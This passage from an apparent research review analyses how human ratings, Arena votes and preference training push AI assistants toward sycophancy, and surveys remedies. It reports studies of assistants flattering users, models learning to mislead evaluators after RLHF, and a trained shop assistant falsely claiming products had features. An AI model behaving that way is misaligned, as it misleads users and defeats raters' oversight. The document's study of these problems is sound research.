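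The cases still show something about how people find out that advice was bad. Users who regretted sending a message had often seen it fail, for example when the other person rejected or blocked them. This fits Levine's theory that people usually discover lies through later evidence. Someone who comes to believe that the police are secretly watching them may never get such clear evidence, and most of the users who had adopted false beliefs kept them. A rating given right after a reply can't reflect any of this, and a user who regrets following the advice a month later may never return to change the rating.

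### Length, formatting and tone in public votes

People also rate assistants on public websites that compare them. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Unlike a thumbs-up, this vote compares two answers to the same prompt. By June 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site ranks AI models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each AI model has a strength, β, and the probability that model A beats model B is 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)). Arena uses the strengths that best fit the recorded votes.

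Voters might prefer an answer for its length or layout, which would make some models look stronger than they are. *Does style matter?* (2024), published by LMSYS, the group that ran the site at the time, describes a way to adjust for this. The method adds a term γz to the difference in the models' strengths, where z measures how the two answers differ in style and γ measures how much that difference matters to voters. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, rescaled so that different features can be compared. Before rescaling, z is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens (short pieces of text) and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. If longer answers win more often than the models' strengths can explain, γ is positive.

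LMSYS estimated the effect of length on votes (γ) at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaled length measure is in standard deviations, a difference of one standard deviation would give the longer answer about 56% of votes between equally strong models. When LMSYS ranked models by their estimated strengths alone, leaving out these style effects, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

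The adjustment can also overcorrect. A model that explains its reasoning step by step may write longer answers and get more of them right, and the method can't separate how much each contributes to the model's success. Arena publishes several of its rankings both with and without the adjustment.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended the method to emojis and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but after adjustment for the other features, tone had a much smaller estimated effect than length. Adjusting for tone lowered the rank of some models, including an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4. Arena said that Meta should have made clear that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

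### Why these adjustments leave agreement in

None of these features depends on what the voter believes. Chen and colleagues even instructed the model that classified tone to ignore the user's messages. A calm, short answer therefore gets the same adjustment whether or not it takes the voter's side.

Suppose two models are equally good and write answers of the same length, layout and tone. Voters reveal an opinion in 20% of their prompts, and on those prompts model A agrees with them and model B doesn't. If voters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on those prompts and split evenly on the rest, model A will win 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 52% of all votes. The style terms are all zero, so the method will attribute the whole advantage to model A's strength.

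To adjust ratings for agreement, researchers would have to record whether each voter revealed an opinion and which answer sided with it. They would also have to judge whether the agreement was warranted. Otherwise, the adjustment would penalise models for agreeing with people who are right.

Checking facts solves part of this problem. In July 2026 Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with the accuracy of the models' claims, as judged by AI agents that search the web. Accuracy and voters' preferences were only weakly related. This ranking would penalize a model for agreeing with a voter's factual mistake. But the agents skip matters of opinion, such as whether a president is doing a good job, so a model would not be penalized for telling a man that he treated his sister-in-law fairly.

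Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* directly estimates the effect of sycophancy on votes. Prolific, which recruits people for research, had members of the public in Britain and the United States talk to two unnamed models and choose between them, and a language model scored the conversations. In about 50,000 votes up to June 2026, a model's odds of winning were multiplied by 1.33 for each standard deviation by which it was more sycophantic than its opponent. The figure fell to 1.12 when Prolific adjusted for the models' overall strength. At that rate, a model one standard deviation more sycophantic than an equally strong opponent would get about 53% of the votes. How well the model achieved the user's goal had a larger effect, at 1.28. Longer answers did slightly worse, contrary to the results from Arena.

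The drop from 1.33 to 1.12 after allowing for model strength implies that the more sycophantic models tended to win more often overall. Prolific attributes most of the drop to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but weak models lose more often, so they would have made the 1.33 figure smaller. Some of the more sycophantic models may have won because of their sycophancy, in which case allowing for strength removes part of the effect and 1.12 is too low.

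It is also unclear whether voters rewarded agreement or praise, since Prolific describes the feature as both "ungrounded praise" and being agreed with.

Even a perfect ranking could hide a general rise in sycophancy, because it only compares models with one another. If developers trained every model on such votes and all became equally more agreeable, the ranking would stay the same. Prolific has found no sign of such a rise so far, as the newer models in its data are about as sycophantic as the older ones.

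## How unnoticed agreement enters preference data and trained models

Preference data doesn't record why a rater chose an answer. A rater who picks an agreeing answer without noticing that it only repeats the user's opinion therefore leaves the same record as one who checked the answer and found it correct.

### One score for everything a rater likes

Developers usually train reward models with the same Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses to rank assistants, but they apply it to individual answers. If two answers have scores s₁ and s₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)), the logistic function of the difference. An answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred.

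Suppose the score has three parts:

s = quality + agreement bonus + polish bonus

Quality is how good the answer would seem to someone who knew all the facts. The agreement bonus is what raters add because an answer takes the user's side, and the polish bonus is what they add for fluent, confident wording.

In a hypothetical version of the Christmas case, the reply that finds the man at fault is accurate and has a quality of 1.0. The reply that approves of him has a quality of 0.6, but raters give it an agreement bonus of 0.7, for a total of 1.3. If both replies are equally polished, the approving reply scores 0.3 higher and raters choose it 57% of the time. Without the bonus, they would choose the accurate reply 60% of the time.

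Raters can produce such a bonus without enjoying agreement. In the model by Cheng and Reshidi, sycophancy arises because users check unsurprising answers less, and raters could do the same. Suppose 20% of answers contain an error, whether or not they agree with the user, and raters check half of the answers that disagree but only a tenth of those that agree. They will find errors in 10% of the disagreeing answers and 2% of the agreeing ones. The agreeing answers will then win more often, although they are no more accurate.

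Raters who notice the agreement can reduce the bonus, and how they respond can decide which reply wins more often. The two Christmas replies would come out even if 43% of raters noticed the agreement and gave no bonus, or if 23% noticed, gave no bonus and also took off 0.7 points as a penalty. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, seven of the 24 students (29%) described the sycophancy. With that share of raters noticing, the approving reply would win 52% of the time if they only withheld the bonus and 48% if they also applied the penalty.

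Polish can also hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models write answers of varying assertiveness, then compared the errors that paid annotators reported with those found by more careful checking. Assertive wording led the annotators to underestimate the rate of factual errors. If the approving reply about Christmas also had a polish bonus of 0.3, it would win 65% of the time. The reward model would learn only that the reply is ahead by 0.6 points, not whether raters found it better, kinder or more confident.

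### Why more labels don't help

More comparisons make the estimate of this difference more precise but don't remove the bonus. After 100 comparisons of the two Christmas replies, the estimated difference could easily be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.7. After 10,000, it would probably be between 0.26 and 0.34, and it would be much more certain that the reward model would favour the worse reply.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them, so sampling error can't explain the result. For each prompt in which the user holds a false belief, they pair every answer that agrees with the user with every answer that corrects the user. They take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in each pair, then average over the pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry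 formula, these log-odds equal the agreeing answer's score minus the correcting answer's. If the formula describes raters' choices correctly, the trained reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when the average log-odds are above zero.

Asking several people to rate each pair doesn't help if they share the bias. If each of three raters independently has a 57% chance of choosing the approving reply, a majority will choose it 61% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about raters' working conditions. Shared conditions can push many raters in the same direction, so checking whether they agree won't expose the bias.

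Raters may not improve with practice, because they seldom learn which answers were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports two experiments in which psychology students discussed questions with an assistant. When the students learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely more on accurate assistants than on inaccurate ones. Without feedback, their reliance did not change systematically over the trials, although they were still sensitive to accuracy in some circumstances.

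Even raters who make no mistakes can teach a reward model to favour agreement. Suppose users are right in 80% of the prompts in which they give an opinion, and raters always pick the correct answer. The agreeing answer will then win 80% of the comparisons. A reward model that can't identify which users are right will fit the data best by giving agreement a bonus of about 1.4, twice the bonus in the Christmas example. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that data with many valid claims may reward validation for good reasons and still teach the model a broader association between agreement and reward. A reward model that could identify which users are right would avoid this error, but more labels of the same kind would not correct it.

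### Users who rate their own conversations and raters who read someone else's

Raters with opposite opinions can cancel out each other's bias for or against a position, even when each favors answers that agree with them. Suppose half of all users support gun control and half oppose it, and each rates answers to their own question. They all give a bonus of 0.7 to the answer that takes their side, and the answers are otherwise equally good. Supporters and opponents will each choose the answer that agrees with them 67% of the time. Across all users, each answer wins half its comparisons, so the data contains no bias for or against gun control.

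A reward model scores an answer together with the user's prompt, which often reveals the user's opinion. The answer that agrees with the prompt wins 67% of the time, whichever side of an issue the user takes, so the reward model can learn to favour agreement with whoever is asking. Shapira and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the data covers both sides.

When paid raters judge other people's conversations, their preferences for their own opinions can cancel out. Suppose a supporter of gun control wrote the prompt, half the raters support gun control and half oppose it, and each rater chooses the answer that matches their own opinion 67% of the time. Supporters will then choose the answer favouring gun control 67% of the time and opponents 33% of the time, which averages 50%. The preferences cancel only partly if raters tend to share users' opinions. If 70% of the raters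 share the user's view, the answer that agrees with the user is chosen 57% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on users' ratings of their own conversations produces more sycophantic assistants than training on independent raters' judgements. They did not test this. Independent raters could also favour agreement for other reasons. For example, they may think the user is mistaken but still prefer a supportive reply because it seems kinder.

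The psychology of targets and observers also suggests that thumbs-up clicks and paid ratings will differ. The clicks come from targets, who have a stake in the verdict. In the vignettes and live chats of Cheng and colleagues, people rated the approving assistant's replies about 9% higher in quality. Paid raters are closer to the observers studied by Rehani and colleagues, whose trust fell when a chatbot fawned but did not change when it agreed. Such raters might penalise compliments but neither reward nor penalise agreement.

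However, those observers answered direct questions about sycophancy, whereas a paid rater usually only decides which answer is more helpful. The observers' ratings of how much the sycophantic and challenging chatbots agreed with users differed by 1.97 points on a five-point scale in conversations about moral questions, but by 1.53 in personal ones. Observers may therefore find agreement harder to notice in personal advice, where it is especially common.

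### What human comparisons favour

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues looked for the agreement bonus in about 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which paid workers chose the more helpful of two answers. They used a language model to label the answers for features such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then estimated how well each feature predicted the workers' choices. Agreement was among the strongest predictors. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary of the result, raters were more likely to prefer answers that agreed with the user's beliefs even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

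The same researchers had people compare corrections of common misconceptions with persuasive answers that endorsed the misconceptions. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. This fits the idea that raters reward agreement partly because they can't tell that the answer is wrong.

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined more recent data and separated justified from unjustified agreement. They used HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries chose among four answers. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to rate how far each answer agreed, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In a separate check, the model's judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate matched human experts' judgements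 about 92% of the time.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable answer was preferred.

| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
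| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreeable answers weak, and argue that the data doesn't support the simple claim that raters generally like to be flattered. But the overall margins look small partly because the two answers were equally agreeable in many pairs, including 70% of those in Community Alignment. When one answer was more agreeable, raters preferred it about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The 59% is slightly higher than the 57% in the Christmas example, though it includes cases in which the more agreeable answer was better.

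The largest margin in the table is for mistaken moral and interpersonal claims on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts. The man who asked about Christmas would be in this group. The margin would be clearly above zero even if the group contained only about 100 comparisons, the minimum for inclusion. Workers on HH-RLHF, who were told to choose as if they had written the requests, showed much less preference for agreement with such claims.

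This is consistent with the conjecture that people favour agreement more when they have a real stake in the answer. But the datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and the models that wrote the answers. On Chatbot Arena, two different models usually write the two answers, so an agreeable answer may have won because a better model wrote it. To test the conjecture properly, researchers would have to show the same pairs of answers to both the users who wrote the prompts and independent raters.

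### How training enlarges a small preference

A modest preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the assistant. Developers train the assistant to earn high scores from the reward model, but penalise it for straying far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight that training gives to reward relative to the penalty.

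Suppose the original assistant approves of the man's conduct 30% of the time and otherwise finds him at fault. The approving reply is still ahead by 0.3 points. With β = 5, training multiplies the odds of approval by e^1.5, or about 4.5, and approval rises to 66%. Without the agreement bonus, the approving reply would be 0.4 points behind, and the same training would cut approval to about 5%. The bonus changed raters' choices by only 17 percentage points, but because of it, training more than doubles the sycophancy instead of removing most of it.

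The effect also depends on how often the assistant approved before training. If it approved only 1% of the time, the same training would raise that to about 4%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has little effect when the original model is confident of its answer whatever the user believes. By this reasoning, preference training should do the most damage on questions where the model could go either way, which are common in family quarrels.

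Training could also make sycophancy harder to notice if raters penalize only the flattery they recognize. Suppose the assistant finds the man at fault in 70% of its responses, approves quietly in 27% and gushes in the other 3%. Raters prefer quiet approval to criticism in 60% of comparisons, but they notice the gushing and prefer it to criticism in only 1%. With β = 5, training raises quiet approval to 75% of responses and nearly eliminates gushing.

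Jiaxin Wen and colleagues observed a related effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). People had a few minutes to judge whether a model had answered questions about a long text correctly or written a working program. After training on rewards meant to reflect human approval, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. This suggests that raters may be worse at noticing a model's errors after such training than before, although the effect isn't sycophancy, because the model was not siding with anybody's opinion.

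Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts.

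They then had an ordinary model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest. This supports their account of the mechanism. Most prompts were in the second group, so a reward model can favour corrections overall and still make an assistant more sycophantic on many questions.

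### Whether preference training is the main cause

Most of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed blamed preference training for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this by measuring sycophancy at each stage of training in three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have published the intermediate versions. Before preference training, a model learns to predict text, then learns to imitate example replies in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The researchers tested whether the models gave up a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's stated opinions, and affirmed users in personal matters.

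Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Each model's score before that stage was already at least 92% of its score afterwards. The largest changes in personal advice came before preference training, when SmolLM3's score rose from 41% to 77% and the other two models' scores rose by about 30 points. On the test of opinions, OLMo 3's largest single increase came after preference training, when its developers rewarded it for answers that a program could check.

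On the test of opinions, Tülu 3 scored 84.8% before preference training and 92.0% just after it. A model that ignored the user would score 50%, so only the excess over 50% suggests sycophancy. That excess was 34.8 points before preference training, which is 83% of the 42.0 points just after it. Comparing the raw scores instead gives 92%, which slightly understates the effect of preference training. A later stage of training raised the score slightly further, to 93.5%.

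Yang and colleagues also recorded the models' activations to estimate how sycophantic the training data was. For all three models, the preferred answers were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones, as the Bradley–Terry account predicts. But the example replies were about as sycophantic as the preference data, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many of them.

Human preferences may have influenced those example replies. Many were written by larger models already trained on preferences, so a small model could learn sycophancy by imitating a model that had learned it from raters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace this. The preference data for these models is also a poor guide to what human raters prefer. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o judged most of the competing answers. The results are good evidence that fixing the preference stage alone would leave much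 of the sycophancy in such models, but weaker evidence that human approval played little part in creating it.

Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove the agreement bonus. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony into scoring instructions, then trained a small Llama model on the resulting scores. After 1,000 steps, models whose instructions emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than those whose instructions suppressed them. They had picked 20 values likely to have this effect from a list of about 3,600. Values picked at random increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others, so the problem seems to depend on what the developer tells the judge to reward.

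### Is preferring agreement a mistake or a taste?

Someone who asks about a quarrel may want comfort and know that they are getting it. If so, the approving reply is better for them in one respect, and an assistant trained to give it has learned what they want. In such cases, the word "bonus" wrongly suggests that raters are adding something they shouldn't.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain told an "objective" assistant to judge claims on their merits. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, it ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary assistant. The two did almost equally well on a general knowledge test without any pressure, so the objective assistant's advantage came from resisting pressure rather than from knowing more. Yet people who discussed policy with it rated it lower than the ordinary assistant for satisfaction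 (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5), trust (3.73 against 4.26) and respect. A company choosing between the two by these ratings would pick the one that gives in more easily.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction in separate tasks, so this doesn't mean that people preferred wrong answers. The objective assistant may also have seemed colder, since the instructions didn't hold tone constant. In the separate email-writing study, people who used the objective assistant ended up with emails no better than anyone else's. If its firmness made the conversation less pleasant without any benefit participants could see, their low ratings may have been reasonable.

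Which chatbot people rate more highly can depend on what they are asked about it, Braden Hall and William Hart found in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in a Korean article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. Each of 438 people discussed a relationship problem of their own with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or an ordinary one. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who used the challenging chatbot felt that they had learned more, and they wrote longer messages that developed their thoughts further. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

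Asking people which chatbot they enjoyed would therefore produce preference data that favours validation, while asking which one taught them more would produce data that favours challenge. Both could be honest reports of what people valued. Hall and Hart, according to Lee, lean towards the view that people's wish for validation has shaped the chatbots. However, people can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and they might also write longer messages to defend themselves.

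Other evidence suggests that some people knowingly value support. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people who chose the sycophantic assistant said that it understood them, but they were not significantly more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a Reddit user who claimed to be a mental health professional defended ChatGPT's affirming style as a legitimate technique. Another user defended a woman who had found ChatGPT helpful during her divorce even though it never challenged her.

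People's taste for agreement seems to have limits. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their assistant more sycophantic, users liked it slightly less, and the 102 models they examined showed no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want. The agreement bonus probably rises with moderate agreement and then falls, rather than staying fixed at 0.7 points as in the Christmas example.

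When some people deliberately choose supportive replies, their choices can make an assistant worse for people who want something else. Suppose 30% of people who ask about quarrels want comfort and choose the approving reply 83% of the time, while the other 70% want an honest verdict and choose the approving reply 40% of the time. Approval then wins 53% of all comparisons. Unless the prompts show who wants comfort, the reward model will favour approval for everybody. Most users would get an assistant that suits them worse, even though nobody chose a reply by mistake.

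A user's preference also doesn't reflect how a reply affects other people. If the man prefers a reply that says he did nothing wrong, his sister-in-law, who didn't get to rate it, may never get an apology.

Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered an experiment that could distinguish liking an AI's agreement from mistaking it for accuracy. They plan to have 800 Americans answer multiple-choice questions on English, mathematics, and social and political facts. After each of 30 questions, participants will see an AI's answer, estimate how likely it is to be correct and rate it from 0 to 5 stars. The experiment will randomly vary whether the AI is right and whether it agrees with the participant. Half the participants will learn the correct answer before rating the AI's answer, and the other half only afterwards.

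The most informative comparison is between two wrong answers, one that repeats the participant's error and one that makes a different error. Suppose people who don't know the truth rate the agreeing answer one star higher. If the gap disappears among those who do know, people were rewarding agreement because they mistook it for accuracy. If a gap of 0.3 stars remains, that part looks like a preference for agreement itself, and the other 0.7 looks like the result of mistaking agreement for accuracy. That mistake may be understandable, since someone who is usually right has good reason to think an agreeing answer is probably correct.

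Caprini and colleagues also pay participants for accurate estimates and reward them for rating answers according to what they would want from an assistant, which should reduce careless ratings. But their questions all have correct answers that can be revealed to participants, and a family quarrel does not. The closest equivalent would be to show the man what the same assistant told someone who took his sister-in-law's side, before asking him to rate its reply to him. If he saw that it had approved of both of them and still gave his reply five stars, he would be rating it for comfort. If he changed his rating, he had probably taken the reply for an impartial verdict. Researchers could also ask people beforehand whether they wanted support or a judgement, and check whether those who asked for a judgement still favoured the reply that took their side.

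## Tests of remedies for users and for raters

The simplest remedy is to warn users. Recent legislative proposals would put warning labels on chatbots, on the assumption that people who know about a harmful tendency can resist it. The main trial so far suggests that a warning slightly lowers people's opinion of a sycophantic assistant, but it is less clear that the warning protects them.

### Warning labels

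*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an assistant over eight turns. Everyone used the same version of GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions as justified, and only the banner above the chat differed. One group saw no banner, a second read only that the chatbot was AI, and a third also read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw this warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

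The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI made no detectable difference. An AI label did lower trust in the vignettes by Cheng and colleagues, but there the alternative was a human adviser. The shorter sycophancy warning lowered ratings of the assistant's objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, moral trust in it by 0.18 and willingness to use it again by 0.15. The longer warning worked no better overall. Neither warning detectably changed how understood and validated people felt.

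Warned users also rated themselves 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations less in the right, but differences this small could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that warnings change how people see the assistant without reducing its influence. But they had decided in advance to call a label ineffective only if the 95% interval ruled out a benefit large enough to matter, which they set at 0.15 standard deviations. For being in the right, the intervals for the two sycophancy warnings reach 0.19 and 0.20, so neither warning can be called ineffective by that standard. For willingness to repair the relationship, only the longer warning can be called ineffective.

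The effect on people's belief that they were in the right is also not much smaller than the effect on perceived objectivity, so the trial doesn't show that warnings change one more than the other. Even on the most favourable reading, the benefit is modest. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations would be 0.3 points, compared with a gap of about 1 point between approval and disapproval in the live chats of Cheng and colleagues.

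The researchers suggest that people may accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them, which is consistent with the bias blind spot. A warning may also give people too little information to act on. Even the far better informed user simulated by Chandra and colleagues remained vulnerable.

### Instruction modelled on inoculation

Psychologists have had more success against misinformation with "inoculation", which warns people about a false claim and refutes it before they encounter it. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) tested 4,293 registered US voters with inoculation messages that a language model had written about election rumours. The messages reduced belief in the rumours for at least a week.

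Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, found that inoculation made people less likely to choose dubious sources but failed to neutralise the misinformation for those who went on to see it. Similarly, the warning labels made users less keen to return to the assistant but not clearly less influenced by it.

It is also hard to see how anyone could refute a sycophantic reply in advance. Unlike an election rumour, which is the same for everybody, the reply to the man who announced his wife's pregnancy at Christmas depends on his story. A lesson could only teach the general pattern, perhaps by showing people how one assistant answered both sides of the same quarrel.

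General lessons about AI have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. Puppart and Aru (2025) had school students solve mathematical puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some students first read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. These students followed the wrong recommendations about as often as the others, but ignored more of the correct ones.

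### Better judgement or general suspicion

That result is a side effect to look for in any remedy that works by making users wary. The label trial could not have revealed it, because every participant used a sycophantic assistant. A lower rating for objectivity might mean that the warning helped people recognise unwarranted agreement, or that it made them distrust whatever they read.

Distrust of an assistant can do harm when the assistant is right. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Its corrections persuaded people less if they had first read that it was biased against their side. A warning about sycophancy should do less of this harm, because a correction is more convincing from an assistant that usually agrees. The warning would instead harm users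 who are right, by leading them to discount an honest assistant's agreement.

Researchers need to test a warning with both sycophantic and honest assistants to learn whether it improves users' judgement or only makes them more suspicious. Suppose that, without a warning, users call 30% of sycophantic agreement and 10% of honest agreement biased. With a warning, the figures rise to 60% and 40%. Users now catch twice as much sycophancy, but they have become worse at telling the two apart. The standard measure of this ability, d′, falls from 0.76 to 0.51. It is calculated by converting each percentage into a position on a bell curve and taking the distance between them. If users had still called only 10% of honest agreement biased, d′ would have risen to 1.53.

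The honest assistant has to agree with users who are right, and in the same tone as the sycophantic one, or people could tell the two apart by style. Researchers would also have to ask each question from the opposite side to confirm which agreement was honest. Such a study would need many participants. The label trial had about 650 people in each group, so comparing one warning with no warning took about 1,300. To measure equally precisely how much a warning's effect differs between two assistants, researchers would need four groups of about 1,300, or about 5,200 people.

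A few remedies do seem to help people tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research in which sources helped people accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones, while explanations raised their trust in both. But sources can't settle personal questions such as whether someone treated a sister-in-law fairly.

### Asking differently

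Users can also change what the assistant says by rewording their prompts. *Ask don't tell*, by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, found that turning a user's statement into a question reduced sycophancy in language models more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. According to the researchers' employer, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), models were most sycophantic when users said they were "convinced" of something, less so when they said "I believe", and least when they simply stated it. "I believe" also produced more sycophancy than "the user believes".

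The man could therefore ask whether it was wrong to announce the pregnancy at Christmas, or describe himself as if he were someone else, without mentioning that he thinks he did nothing wrong. Rewording the question this way takes almost no effort, and a developer could have the assistant do it automatically. It changes the answer but doesn't help him detect sycophancy. It also leaves his version of events in place, so an assistant could still side with him because of what he left out. The experiments measured what models wrote, not what users did afterwards.

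Asking a sycophantic assistant to argue the opposing case doesn't tell the user which side is right, because it will argue for whatever he requests. He may still learn something he hadn't considered, as people did in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle when the examples didn't depend on their guess. Users on r/ChatGPT recommend giving the assistant a critical persona or a blunt instruction, but *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* records only what they tried, not whether it worked.

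An interface could run the paired test for the user by showing, next to each reply, what the assistant would have told the other person in the quarrel. This should help users detect sycophancy more directly than a warning would, because they would see the answer that is normally hidden. It would double the computation for each reply, and the software would have to reverse the user's opinion without changing the facts. There seems to be no published trial of such an interface. The closest comparison is the neutral assistant in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Most participants chose the sycophantic assistant instead, so many users might switch the second answer off.

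### Changing who rates and what raters know

Developers could take ratings from people with no stake in the user's opinion. The only evidence that this would help is the indirect comparison between paid workers and voters on Chatbot Arena. Independent raters also know less about what the user needed, and they cost money, whereas clicks from users are free.

Giving raters the correct answer, or helping them find it, should remove the part of the agreement bonus that comes from missed errors. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that critiques written by a language model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Their study was not about sycophancy, and a critic model could also be sycophantic. Helping raters in this way also works only where there is an error to find.

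Paired prompts could separate raters' bias from the difference in quality without a known answer. In the earlier hypothetical example, the approving reply was 0.4 points worse, but a bonus of 0.7 for taking the man's side put it 0.3 ahead. Suppose a friend of his sister-in-law asks about the same facts. The bonus then goes to the critical reply, so the approving reply trails by 1.1 points and raters choose it only 25% of the time. The average of +0.3 and −1.1 is −0.4, the true difference in quality, and half the distance between them is 0.7, the bonus.

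This assumes that raters give the same bonus to both askers. It also requires developers to estimate the bonus and subtract it because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, covering both sides in the data is not enough. Collecting every comparison twice doubles the cost of rating, and nobody seems to have published a trial of this with human raters.

### Ratings after the consequences are known

A rating given at the end of a chat is partly a prediction of how well the advice will turn out, so an assistant can raise it by making the user too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), tried to remove this incentive by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

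The main test simulated a shop where a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three to choose from. Only the assistant can see the full list of features. A large Llama model played the customer, decided what to buy and compared pairs of services, which produced 10,000 comparisons for training smaller Llama models. One version of the assistant learned from ratings given straight after the chat, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customer had found out more about the purchase.

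As the assistant trained on immediate ratings, the simulated customers grew more satisfied but their purchases got worse. In one example, it falsely told a customer that two of the televisions had 8K resolution, while the version trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the assistants, 100 for each version. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase had the required feature, and buyers could then return the product. True utility was −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

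| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction was almost the same for both assistants, but one left far fewer people with regrets. A company that collected only thumbs-up clicks at the end of the chat would have had no reason to prefer that assistant.

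Training with hindsight reduced sycophancy only slightly. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 68.5%, the one trained on immediate ratings 70.0% and the one trained with hindsight 66.7%. The shop assistant's main fault was making false claims about products, which is a different problem from siding with a customer's opinion.

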